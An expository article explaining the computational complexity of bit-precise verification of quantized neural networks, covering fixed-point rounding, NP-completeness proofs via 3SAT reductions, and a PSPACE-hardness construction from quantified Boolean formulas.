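# The computational complexity of verifying quantized neural networks bit by bit

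## What a quantized network computes and what verification asks

In a quantized neural network, the weights and neuron values are integers or fixed-point numbers of limited width, often 8 bits or fewer. Engineers quantize networks because arithmetic on short integers uses less memory, time and energy than the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that neural networks normally use. Quantization is standard on phones and embedded controllers, and Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks.

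Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove that a property holds for every input in some set, for instance that no small change to an image of a handwritten 9 makes a classifier classify it as a 3. Most verification tools prove such properties about an exact-arithmetic network, an idealized version that computes with real or rational numbers and never rounds. A quantized network rounds after every layer and cuts off values that grow too large. Its bit-precise semantics is the function it computes on its hardware, including all rounding and cut-offs, and bit-precise verification tries to prove properties of that function.

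Verification is NP-complete over exact arithmetic and remains so for quantized networks with a fixed word width, which is the number of bits that store one neuron value. It becomes PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe is strictly harder, when the width is given in binary and the property can refer to individual bits.

### The fixed-point layer

A fixed-point number is stored as an integer a and stands for a/2^F, where F is the agreed number of fractional bits. With F = 2, the integer 6 stands for 1.5. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner) converts a trained network by multiplying every weight by 2^F and rounding the result to an integer. The product of two such integers has 2F fractional bits, so the hardware must divide each sum of products by 2^F to return to the original format. This division takes little computation on binary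 words because it only requires dropping the lowest F bits.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define the layer by three steps. Each neuron carries them out on the values x_1, …, x_n from the layer before, with its own integer weights w_1, …, w_n, bias b, shift k and output width N:

1. the weighted sum x' = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b;
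2. the bit-shift y = ⌊x'·2^(−k)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to an integer;
3. the clamp z = max(0, min(2^N − 1, y)), which cuts the value off at 0 below and at 2^N − 1 above.

The clamp replaces the ReLU, the function max(0, x) that most exact-arithmetic networks apply at this point. The sum x' needs a wider register than the inputs. A product of two 8-bit numbers takes up to 16 bits, and a sum of 784 such products, one for each pixel of a small image, takes about 27. Hardware usually holds x' in 32 bits, so the sum does not overflow and only the shift and the clamp lose information.

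For example, a neuron with weights 5 and −3, bias 2, shift k = 2 and width N = 4 has an output between 0 and 15.

| Inputs | Sum x' | Exact x'/4 | After the shift, y | After the clamp, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 23 | 5.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 and 2 | 71 | 17.75 | 17 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | −5 | −1.25 | −2 | 0 |

An exact-arithmetic neuron with the same clamp outputs 5.75, 15 and 0, so the two neurons differ only on the first pair of inputs, by 0.75. This is the largest error the quantized neuron can make in one evaluation, because a shift by k bits loses at most 1 − 2^(−k). The next layer multiplies the error by its own weights and adds a new error.

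Read with two fractional bits, the first row computes 1.25·1.5 − 0.75·0.75 + 0.125. The exact result is 1.4375, but the quantized neuron returns 1.25. If training had produced the weights 1.3 and −0.7, which round to 1.25 and −0.75, the original network would have returned 1.55. The change from 1.55 to 1.4375 happens once, at conversion, and a verifier can handle it by taking the rounded weights as given. The change from 1.4375 to 1.25 makes bit-precise verification a different problem, because it depends on the input and happens in every neuron on every evaluation.

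Rounding conventions vary, and the differences can change the output bits. Henzinger and colleagues describe their second step as rounding to the nearest value, but their formula is a floor; adding 2^(k−1) to the bias makes it round to the nearest value. Giacobbe and colleagues add the bias after the shift and round towards zero. Rounding down and rounding towards zero give the same output if the bias is added before the shift, because they differ only on negative sums and the clamp sets those to 0. They can give different outputs if the bias is added after the shift. For example, with a sum of −3, a shift by one bit and a bias of 5, rounding down gives 3 and rounding towards zero gives 4.

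### Rounding as two inequalities

Solvers and proofs handle inequalities more easily than floors. By definition, y = ⌊x'/2^k⌋ holds for an integer y exactly when y ≤ x'/2^k < y + 1. Multiplying by 2^k gives 2^k·y ≤ x' < 2^k·y + 2^k, and because x' is an integer too, the strict inequality can give way to a weak one:

2^k·y ≤ x' ≤ 2^k·y + 2^k − 1.

For x' = 23 and k = 2, this becomes 4y ≤ 23 ≤ 4y + 3. The left inequality gives y ≤ 5.75 and the right gives y ≥ 5, so the only possible integer is 5. If y must be an integer, the two inequalities describe rounding exactly, but over the real numbers they allow every value from 5 to 5.75.

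### The reachability problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a condition φ on its inputs and a condition ψ on its outputs. The property holds if f(x) satisfies ψ for every input x that satisfies φ. An input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ is a counterexample, and verifying the property means showing that none exists.

Complexity theorists study verification as a search for a counterexample. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) formulates this search as a reachability problem: given a network, a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, decide whether some input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. To verify a property, one uses its violation as the output condition. A "no" answer then proves that the property holds, while a "yes" comes with an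 input that violates it.

The neuron from the table shows that whether a property holds can depend on the arithmetic. Let the first input be 6 or 7 and the second 2 or 3, and let the property be 4z ≥ 23, meaning the output z is at least 5.75. On the four possible inputs, the exact-arithmetic neuron returns 5.75, 6.5, 7 and 7.75, so the property holds. The quantized neuron returns 5, 6, 7 and 7, so the property fails on the inputs 6 and 3, where the output is 5. Rounding can also make a property hold when it fails in exact arithmetic. On the inputs 6 and 3 alone, z ≤ 5.5 fails for the exact neuron but holds for the quantized one.

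The same gap, in this case between real and floating-point arithmetic, has invalidated proofs about trained networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier (one designed to return either a proof or a counterexample), on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). Jia and Rinard ran the classifiers under five implementations of the same convolution on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Starting from 32 test images in each dataset, they dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust, used the verifier to find a neighbouring image on which the classifier's margin almost vanished, and then randomly altered that neighbour in steps of at most 2·10^(−7). In 82 of 320 cases, this produced a misclassified image inside the region that MIPVerify had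 certified as free of them. The rate ranged from 1 in 32 to 25 in 32, depending on the dataset and implementation. Jia and Rinard deliberately placed their images at the edge of the certified region, so the overall rate does not estimate how often certificates fail on ordinary inputs, but a single exception disproves a guarantee about every input in a region. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so the verifier's own arithmetic was partly at fault.

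Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that correctly bounds a network's exact-arithmetic output can miss outputs of the deployed floating-point network. The main cause is that floating-point sums depend on the order of additions. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Continental (2026), the car-parts maker, reported in slides a verifier that handles changing orders, and publication is forthcoming.

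Both papers suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a solution. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order, so a quantized network computes a single function that a verifier can analyze. The verifier has to analyze that function at its exact word width, because robustness at one width does not guarantee robustness at another, as Giacobbe and colleagues showed.

### Linear and bit-vector specifications

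The complexity of verification depends on the language used to state the conditions on inputs and outputs. A linear specification is a conjunction of linear inequalities. The example above used one, with 6 ≤ x_1 ≤ 7 and 2 ≤ x_2 ≤ 3 for the inputs and 4z < 23 for the violation.

Robustness of a digit classifier can be expressed in the same form. Suppose the original image is labelled 9. Two inequalities for each pixel keep the altered image within a fixed distance of the original, and the label stays 9 if the output for 9 is at least as large as each of the other nine outputs. Robustness fails if the output for 0 is larger, or the output for 1 is larger, and so on. A conjunction of inequalities cannot express this disjunction, so checking robustness takes nine reachability questions, one for each wrong digit. The classifier is robust if all nine answers are "no".

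A bit-vector specification treats values as words of bits. Alsmann and colleagues build it from equations between words, which may combine variables and constants with bitwise AND, OR and NOT. The equations can then be combined with logical "and" and "not". For example, with & for bitwise AND, the formula z & 0001 = 0000 requires the last bit of a 4-bit output z to be 0, so the output must be even. No linear specification can define the set of even outputs, because if two points satisfy a conjunction of linear inequalities, so does their midpoint, and the midpoint of 4 and 6 is 5, which is odd.

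The language contains neither addition nor "less than", but the network can compute both. Henzinger and colleagues add one output neuron for each inequality a_1·z_1 + … + a_m·z_m + c ≥ 0, which computes the left-hand side and shifts away everything except the sign bit. The shift must treat the word as unsigned, because a signed shift would turn a negative sum into −1, which the clamp would then turn into 0. A neuron with weights −a_1, …, −a_m, bias −c and no shift avoids this problem, because its clamped output is 0 exactly when the inequality holds. With a few extra neurons, bit-vector specifications can therefore express every Boolean combination of linear inequalities over the outputs. They can also express properties of single bits.

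### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity theory classifies decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input, by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Growth counts as moderate if it is at most polynomial in that length. The classification concerns the worst case, so a problem can be hard in this sense even if most instances that arise in practice are easy.

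A problem belongs to **NP** if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the certificate, and a computer can check it in a single pass through the formula, though finding one may take a long search.

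**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard example is deciding whether a Boolean formula with quantifiers is true. The order of the quantifiers matters. Over the values true and false, "for every a there is a b such that a differs from b" is true, but "there is a b such that for every a, a differs from b" is false. An algorithm can try both values of each variable in turn and reuse the same memory, so it needs little memory but may take exponential time. These formulas don't seem to have short certificates like those in NP, because the right choice of b can depend on every variable before it, and a table of those choices needs one entry for each combination of their values.

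**NEXPTIME** resembles NP with exponential bounds: certificates may be exponentially long, and checking them may take exponential time.

Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast method for B also yields one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Hardness puts a lower bound on a problem's difficulty and membership puts an upper bound on it, so a problem known only to be PSPACE-hard may be harder than everything in PSPACE.

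In papers, the claim that neural network verification is NP-complete refers to reachability, the problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is a natural short certificate for this problem. Safety is the complementary problem of deciding whether there is no counterexample. Nobody knows whether the absence of a counterexample always has a short certificate too, but most theorists think it does not. This distinction does not matter for PSPACE, since an algorithm with polynomial memory can reverse its answer.

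Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in NEXPTIME. By the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, NEXPTIME contains problems outside NP, so at least one of these inclusions is strict. Theorists believe both are, but no one has proved it for either. A PSPACE-hardness result for verification therefore places the problem outside NP only if NP and PSPACE differ. Theorists also believe, without proof, that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time.

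### Widths written as numerals

All these definitions measure time, memory and certificate size against the length of the input, so how the input is written is part of the problem's definition. A word width n can be written in unary, which takes n symbols, or as an ordinary numeral. A binary numeral of d digits can represent any width up to 2^d − 1, so twenty digits are enough to specify words of a million bits.

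In *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere measured how much a formula grows when it is translated into operations on single bits. Their example was x + y ≠ y + x, where x and y are words of a million bits each. The file holding the formula has 138 bytes. Solvers for such formulas usually begin by translating operations on words into a circuit of gates on single bits. With most simplifications switched off, that circuit took 103 megabytes, and the version for a satisfiability solver took a gigabyte. Increasing the width to ten million bits adds only two bytes to the file, but the tools could no longer process it.

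The same arithmetic undermines the certificate argument for membership in NP. A counterexample consists of input values, and a value can be exponentially longer than the binary number that specifies its width. A million-bit value, for example, has a width that can be written in twenty binary digits. Kovásznai and colleagues proved that satisfiability for the full logic of bit-vectors, with addition, multiplication and shifts, is NP-complete for unary widths and NEXPTIME-complete for binary ones. Henzinger and colleagues note, however, that satisfiability for the restricted language of bit-vector specifications stays NP-complete even with binary widths. Their PSPACE-hardness theorem depends on combining that language with a network.

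No deployed network has neurons a million bits wide, and for widths of 4 to 8 bits, binary and unary notation hardly differ in length. Alsmann and colleagues nevertheless see a practical case for each. If a network comes with exact weights and a recommended width, that width is given as a numeral, so the binary measure fits. If the network is already implemented on hardware, the width corresponds to physical registers, so the unary measure is more realistic. If the weights are stored at full width, the description of the network is at least as long as one of its words, so a counterexample has polynomial length however the width is written.

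## Why verification is NP-complete over exact arithmetic and at a fixed word width

The obvious certificate for reachability is a counterexample, provided it is short enough. A counterexample for a quantized network is a list of short words, but one for an exact-arithmetic network is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so proving membership in NP takes more work in the exact case.

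Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, claimed in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks with linear specifications is NP-complete. They argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check that the input and output meet their specifications. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that this argument doesn't limit the length of the guessed input.

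Over exact arithmetic, a network's only counterexample may have an infinite binary expansion. For example, a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, ReLU(3x − 1) and ReLU(1 − 3x), can output their sum, |3x − 1|. The only counterexample to the claim that this output is always positive is x = 1/3, which is short as a fraction but is 0.010101… in binary. A proof of membership in NP therefore has to show that every network with a counterexample has one made up of short fractions.

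### Activation patterns as certificates

Sälzer and Lange avoided the difficulty by guessing an activation pattern instead of the input. The pattern has one bit per ReLU neuron, which records whether the neuron is active (its weighted sum is positive) or inactive (the sum is negative). If the sum is exactly 0, either label is allowed, because the output is 0 both ways. A network with 1,000 ReLU neurons therefore has 1,000-bit patterns, whatever its weights and inputs are.

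Once the pattern is fixed, the network contains only linear formulas. For a neuron with weighted sum s and output z, the equation z = ReLU(s) turns into one of two simpler sets of constraints:

- if the neuron is active, z = s and s ≥ 0;
- if the neuron is inactive, z = 0 and s ≤ 0.

Active neurons then act as the identity and inactive ones output zero, while the inequalities on s exclude inputs that would produce a different pattern. Together with the conditions on inputs and outputs, these constraints form a linear program, a system of linear inequalities over real variables that is solvable in polynomial time.

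Any solution of the program contains an input that makes the answer to the reachability question "yes". Conversely, every such input has a pattern and solves the program for that pattern. The answer is therefore "yes" exactly when at least one pattern has a solvable program, so any such pattern is a valid certificate. In the example, marking the first neuron active and the second inactive gives 3x − 1 ≥ 0, 1 − 3x ≤ 0 and the output condition 3x − 1 = 0. The solution is x = 1/3, which the solver returns as a fraction.

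Misclassification usually involves a strict inequality, for instance that the output for 0 exceeds the output for 9. Linear programs normally allow only weak inequalities, so the program adds a variable t ≤ 1, requires the output for 0 to be at least the output for 9 plus t, and maximizes t. The strict inequality is achievable if the maximum is positive.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the journal version of their paper, also supplies the missing bound on the length of inputs. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length. One can find such a solution by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving them, which gives fractions whose numerators and denominators are determinants of the coefficients. So a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does. The guess-and-check procedure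 of Katz and colleagues was correct after all, but its justification depends on activation patterns.

The same proof gives an algorithm that tries every pattern and solves the linear program for each. A network with k ReLU neurons requires 2^k programs, so ten ReLU neurons require 1,024 and a hundred require about 10^30, regardless of the number of inputs. For any fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, verification over exact arithmetic therefore takes polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange concluded that the hardness comes from the ReLU neurons and not from the real-valued inputs.

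Their journal version extends the argument to all activations with finitely many linear pieces. The certificate then records which piece each neuron operates on. A clamp without rounding has three pieces, so the certificate for an exact-arithmetic network with clamps needs one of three symbols per neuron. A similar extension covers specifications with disjunctions, because the certificate can record which disjunct holds. A verifier can therefore combine the nine reachability questions for a digit classifier's robustness into a single question that is still in NP.

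### The reduction from 3SAT

NP-hardness follows from a reduction from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas that are conjunctions of clauses. Each clause is a disjunction of three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The reduction turns each formula into a network and a pair of linear conditions, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Alsmann and colleagues summarize a version that assembles the network from small subnetworks, which they call gadgets:

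- **Literal:** ReLU(x) for the variable X and ReLU(1 − x) for its negation ¬X.
- **Clause:** ReLU(ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)), where s is the sum of the three literal outputs. The result equals s up to s = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that.
- **Conjunction:** ReLU(c_1 + … + c_n − (n − 1)), where c_1, …, c_n are the clause outputs. If these are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

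These gadgets work as intended on inputs of 0 and 1, but real-valued inputs can also lie in between. The input condition can require 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but it cannot allow both 0 and 1 while excluding their midpoint, ½. Without a further check, the reduction would fail. For example, the eight clauses that contain X, Y and Z with every combination of negations cannot all be satisfied, because each assignment makes exactly one of them false. But if all three inputs are ½, each clause has s = 1.5 and outputs 1, so the conjunction also outputs 1.

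The reduction therefore needs a gadget that outputs 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and something positive in between. The function min(x, 1 − x) has this property. It equals ½ − |x − ½|, and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so

min(x, 1 − x) = ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½).

An outer ReLU around the right-hand side changes nothing for x between 0 and 1, because the value is never negative there.

Alsmann and colleagues print a different formula, ReLU(ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½), which appears to be a misprint. Changing the second ReLU(½ − x) to ReLU(x − ½) does not fix it, because the expression inside the outer ReLU is then −min(x, 1 − x), which is never positive for x between 0 and 1.

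| x | Gadget from min(x, 1 − x) | Formula as printed | Printed formula with the repeated term replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The printed formula rejects the valid input 0 and wrongly accepts ½, and the partly corrected version accepts every input. The original gadget of Sälzer and Lange has no outer ReLU. It outputs −min(x, 1 − x), which is 0 only at 0 and 1, so the misprint does not affect the theorem.

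The full reduction attaches one such check to each input. Its input condition requires every input to lie between 0 and 1, and its output condition requires the conjunction to output 1 and all checks to output 0. For the formula (X ∨ Y ∨ Z) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬Y ∨ Z), three inputs give the following values:

| x, y, z | Clause sums | Clause outputs | Conjunction | Checks | Output condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
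| 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | holds |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | fails |
| ½, ½, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | ½, ½, 0 | fails |

The first row corresponds to a satisfying assignment. In the second row, the second clause is false. The third row would pass without the checks.

Any satisfying assignment gives an input that meets both conditions. Conversely, if an input meets both conditions, the checks force every x to be 0 or 1, and the conjunction guarantees that these values make every clause true. The network has a few neurons per variable and clause, plus some that carry values unchanged from one layer to the next, so constructing it takes polynomial time. Reachability over exact arithmetic is therefore NP-hard, and since the certificates from the previous subsection show that it is in NP, it is NP-complete.

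The original reduction of Katz and colleagues failed because its check on the inputs was too weak. To allow only inputs within a small tolerance ε of 0 or 1, they required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that x = 2ε gives 0 and passes. Every x between 0 and 1 passes if ε is at most ½, so the eight unsatisfiable clauses above would produce a "yes". In an extended version of their paper, Katz and colleagues repaired the check by raising the lower limit from 0 to ε/2, but according to Sälzer and Lange, the argument for membership in NP still lacked a bound on the length of inputs.

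Sälzer and Lange also rejected a 2018 hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign function to turn real numbers into truth values. The sign function maps −3 and −1 to the same value, but after adding 2 to each, the signs differ. Two numbers that represent the same truth value can therefore produce sums with different signs, and the network can have solutions that correspond to no satisfying assignment. The claim of NP-completeness is still true despite these errors.

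### Hardness in very small networks

The network in the reduction has several layers and many outputs, which raises the question of whether simpler networks are easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

y = Σ_i [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j),

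where s_j is the sum of the three literals in clause j. The conditions are 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for every input and y = n/2. Each bracket equals |x_i − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The terms for the clauses can only lower y, and they are all 0 only if every clause has a sum of at least 1. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs encode a satisfying assignment. For the two-clause formula, n/2 is 1.5. The inputs 1, 0, 0 give 1.5, the inputs 1, 1, 0 give 0.5 because of the false clause, and the inputs ½, ½, 0 also give 0.5 because two brackets vanish.

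Verification over exact arithmetic also stays NP-hard when the weights are restricted to a few values. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, where c and d are any two positive rational numbers. Their construction uses eight layers and produces other constants by passing d through chains of neurons. For example, two multiplications by −c turn d into d·c². The result covers weights and biases limited to −1, 0 and 1 (c = d = 1), where the check for truth values becomes 1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 exactly at x = −1 and x = 1.

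Having few inputs helps somewhat, because it limits how many patterns of active and inactive neurons can occur across regions of the input space. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions, each with its own pattern. A hundred neurons have 2^100 conceivable patterns, but with two inputs there are at most 5,051 regions. With L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows roughly as n^(L·d) at worst.

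Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* whether any method can do much better than enumerating these regions. They studied a special case of verification, deciding whether a network can produce a positive output. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, every algorithm needs time n raised to a power proportional to d. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, because each extra layer can multiply the number of linear pieces.

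All these constructions use carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian (2026) argues in a technical report, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, that verification remains hard when the weights change slightly at random. In his model, an adversary chooses a network, and then independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11) is added to each weight and bias. The noisy parameters are rounded to a fine grid, but the network still computes exactly. Soltanalian proves that no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error.

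Soltanalian's proof starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. He builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU neurons per clause. Its maximum output is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. The maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3·m otherwise, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it exceeds the margin with probability at most e^(−m/8). The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the theorem does not imply that trained networks are hard to verify.

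### Quantized networks at a fixed width

For a network whose weights are already quantized, membership in NP has a much shorter proof. The counterexample itself is the certificate, and checking it takes three steps:

1. check that the input satisfies the input condition;
2. run the network on it, with all shifts and clamps;
3. check that the output satisfies the output condition.

For an image of 784 pixels with 8 bits each, the certificate has 6,272 bits. Running a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and ten outputs on this image takes about 51,000 multiplications of short integers. Alsmann and colleagues count each arithmetic operation as a single step. Counting bit operations instead changes little, because multiplying two N-bit numbers by the school method takes about N² bit operations. The certificate stays short at any width if the weights are stored at full width.

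This argument works for both specification languages. Checking a linear specification takes a few multiplications, additions and comparisons. To check a bit-vector specification, a computer evaluates the formula from the innermost terms outwards. Each AND, OR, NOT or equality takes one pass through the N bits of a word, so the total time is at most proportional to N times the length of the formula. The condition z & 0001 = 0000, for example, takes one pass for the AND and one for the comparison. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete with either linear or bit-vector specifications. They also state NP-completeness for linear specifications when the width is given as a separate binary numeral.

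An activation pattern would not be a sufficient certificate here. Fixing it removes the choice in each ReLU, but each shift still introduces an integer unknown, the rounded value, which two inequalities relate to the sum. The constraints then form an integer program, and solving integer programs is NP-hard in general. Allowing the unknowns to be non-integers can change the answer. For example, the network that computes |3x − 1| reaches 0 over exact arithmetic but not over fixed-point numbers of any width, because an input a/2^F would need 3a = 2^F, and no power of two is divisible by 3.

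The reduction from 3SAT that proves hardness is simpler over integers. If the inputs are integers, the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 leaves only 0 and 1, so the reduction doesn't need gadgets to check that each input is 0 or 1. A bit-vector specification can express the same condition by requiring every bit of x except the last to be 0. The remaining gadgets use weights of 1 and −1 and integer biases, so all shifts can be by zero bits and no rounding occurs. Alsmann and colleagues instead keep all the gadgets and observe that every non-trivial number format represents 0, ½ and 1 exactly.

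Their proof does not show that verification is hard when the width stays constant, for example at 8 bits, and only the network grows. The conjunction gadget adds n clause outputs and subtracts n − 1, so the width it needs for whole numbers grows with the formula, at about log₂ n bits. A formula with 1,000 clauses needs a bias of −999, which does not fit into a signed 8-bit word.

Arranging the conjunction as a tree removes this limitation. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. One layer of such neurons combines the clause outputs in pairs, the next layer combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. For 1,000 clauses, this takes 999 neurons in ten layers, plus neurons that carry leftover values forward. Each clause can use a gadget from Sälzer and Lange in which no neuron has more than two inputs:

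ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a − b) − c)),

where a, b and c are the literals. If all three are 0, the inner neurons output 1 and 1 and the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the middle neuron outputs 0 and the result is 1.

In this network, every neuron outputs 0 or 1, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every partial sum lies between −2 and 2. Signed three-bit words can hold all these numbers, however long the formula is. Verification therefore remains NP-hard at every constant width of three bits or more, with either specification language. The clamps never cut off a value above 1, so the overflow rule makes no difference.

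Verifying an ordinary 8-bit network is NP-complete, as it is for an exact-arithmetic network, whether or not the specification uses bit vectors. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but no known method finds one or rules it out in polynomial time on all instances. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image may change by at most one brightness level, there are up to 3^784, or about 10^374, possible images.

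NP-completeness guarantees polynomial-time translations between verification over exact arithmetic and verification at a fixed word width, but a translation may produce a much larger instance. It therefore does not support the inference by Alsmann and colleagues that sound verifiers for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with existing tools for real-valued networks. The two problems also have different easy cases. With a single input, verification over exact arithmetic is NP-hard if the network can be arbitrarily deep, but an 8-bit network with one input has only 256 possible input values, so a computer can try them all. With a fixed number of ReLU neurons, the exact-arithmetic problem takes polynomial time, but the quantized problem is NP-hard even without any ReLU.

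The PSPACE-hardness theorem of Henzinger and colleagues does not cover an ordinary 8-bit network, because it requires words that can be exponentially longer than the network's description.

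## The proof that verification can be PSPACE-hard

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verification can be PSPACE-hard. Their proof turns every quantified Boolean formula into a small network with very long words.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers networks whose neurons compute a weighted sum, a bit-shift and a clamp. It makes these assumptions about how the problem is written:

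- Word widths and bit-shifts are binary numerals, so k + 1 digits can specify words of 2^k bits or a shift by 2^k places.
- The output condition is a bit-vector specification, whose constants are binary numerals too.
- There is no input condition, so the search for a counterexample covers every possible combination of input words.

Under these assumptions, reachability is PSPACE-hard. Leaving the inputs unrestricted makes the theorem stronger, because a problem that allows input conditions also includes every instance without them. Henzinger and colleagues state the result for the complementary question, whether a property holds on all inputs, but a problem is PSPACE-hard exactly when its complement is.

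The conference paper sketches the proof, and the appendix of the technical report gives the details. Some of the numbers in that appendix are wrong, but the theorem still holds once they are corrected.

### True quantified Boolean formulas

The reduction starts from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a Boolean formula with quantifiers is true. Complexity theorists call it TQBF, for true quantified Boolean formulas. An instance has the form

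Q_1 x_1 Q_2 x_2 … Q_n x_n φ(x_1, …, x_n),

where each Q_i is either ∀ ("for every") or ∃ ("there is") and φ is a propositional formula without quantifiers. A variable is universal if it follows ∀ and existential if it follows ∃.

The value of an existential variable may depend only on the universal variables to its left. A truth table can describe this dependence by listing one value for each combination of those variables. The formula is true exactly when some set of truth tables, one for each existential variable, makes φ true for every assignment to the universal variables.

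Let k be the number of universal variables in the formula. The truth table for an existential variable has 2^u entries, where u is the number of universal variables to its left. In ∀a ∃y ∀b ∃z φ, for example, k is 2, the table for y has two entries and the table for z has four. A table can have up to 2^k entries, which is about a million when k is 20.

### One bit position for each case

The universal variables have 2^k combinations of values, and φ must hold in all of them. Henzinger and colleagues use words of 2^k bits and assign one bit position to each combination, so a variable's word lists its value under every combination.

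Bitwise AND, OR and NOT act on each bit position separately, so evaluating φ once on these words evaluates it in all 2^k cases. The result is all ones exactly when φ holds in every case.

The cases need a fixed order, and in the proof the leftmost universal variable changes fastest. With two universal variables a and b, the order is:

| Position, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
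| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So a has the word 0101 and b has the word 0011. In general, the word of a universal variable alternates between 2^u zeros and 2^u ones, starting with zeros.

The word of an existential variable contains the truth table that the search has to find, so it is not fixed. The u universal variables to its left go through all their combinations of values in the first 2^u positions and then repeat them in the same order. Since the existential variable may depend only on those variables, its word must also repeat its first 2^u bits until the end.

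The smallest interesting formulas have one universal variable x and one existential variable y. Encoding them takes two-bit words, and the word for x is 01. The bit-vector language has no symbol for XOR, which is true when its two arguments differ, but (x & ~y) | (~x & y) expresses it, where & is AND, | is OR and ~ is NOT.

| Formula | Possible words for y | x XOR y for each | Is 11 among them? |
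|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x ∃y (x XOR y) | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 01, 00, 11, 10 | yes, for y = 10 |
| ∃y ∀x (x XOR y) | 00, 11 | 01, 10 | no |

In ∀x ∃y, the value of y may depend on x, so all four words are possible. The word 10 means that y is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. Since 01 XOR 10 = 11, the formula is true. In ∃y ∀x, y must have the same value in both cases, so its word can only be 00 or 11. Neither gives 11 when XORed with 01, so the formula is false.

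With four-bit words, an existential variable can depend on some universal variables but not others. In ∀a ∃y ∀b (y XOR b), the word for b is 0011, so the word for y would have to be 1100. But y may depend only on a, so the last two bits of its word must repeat the first two. They don't in 1100, so the formula is false. If ∃y moves to the end, y may depend on both a and b, so its word can be 1100 and the formula is true.

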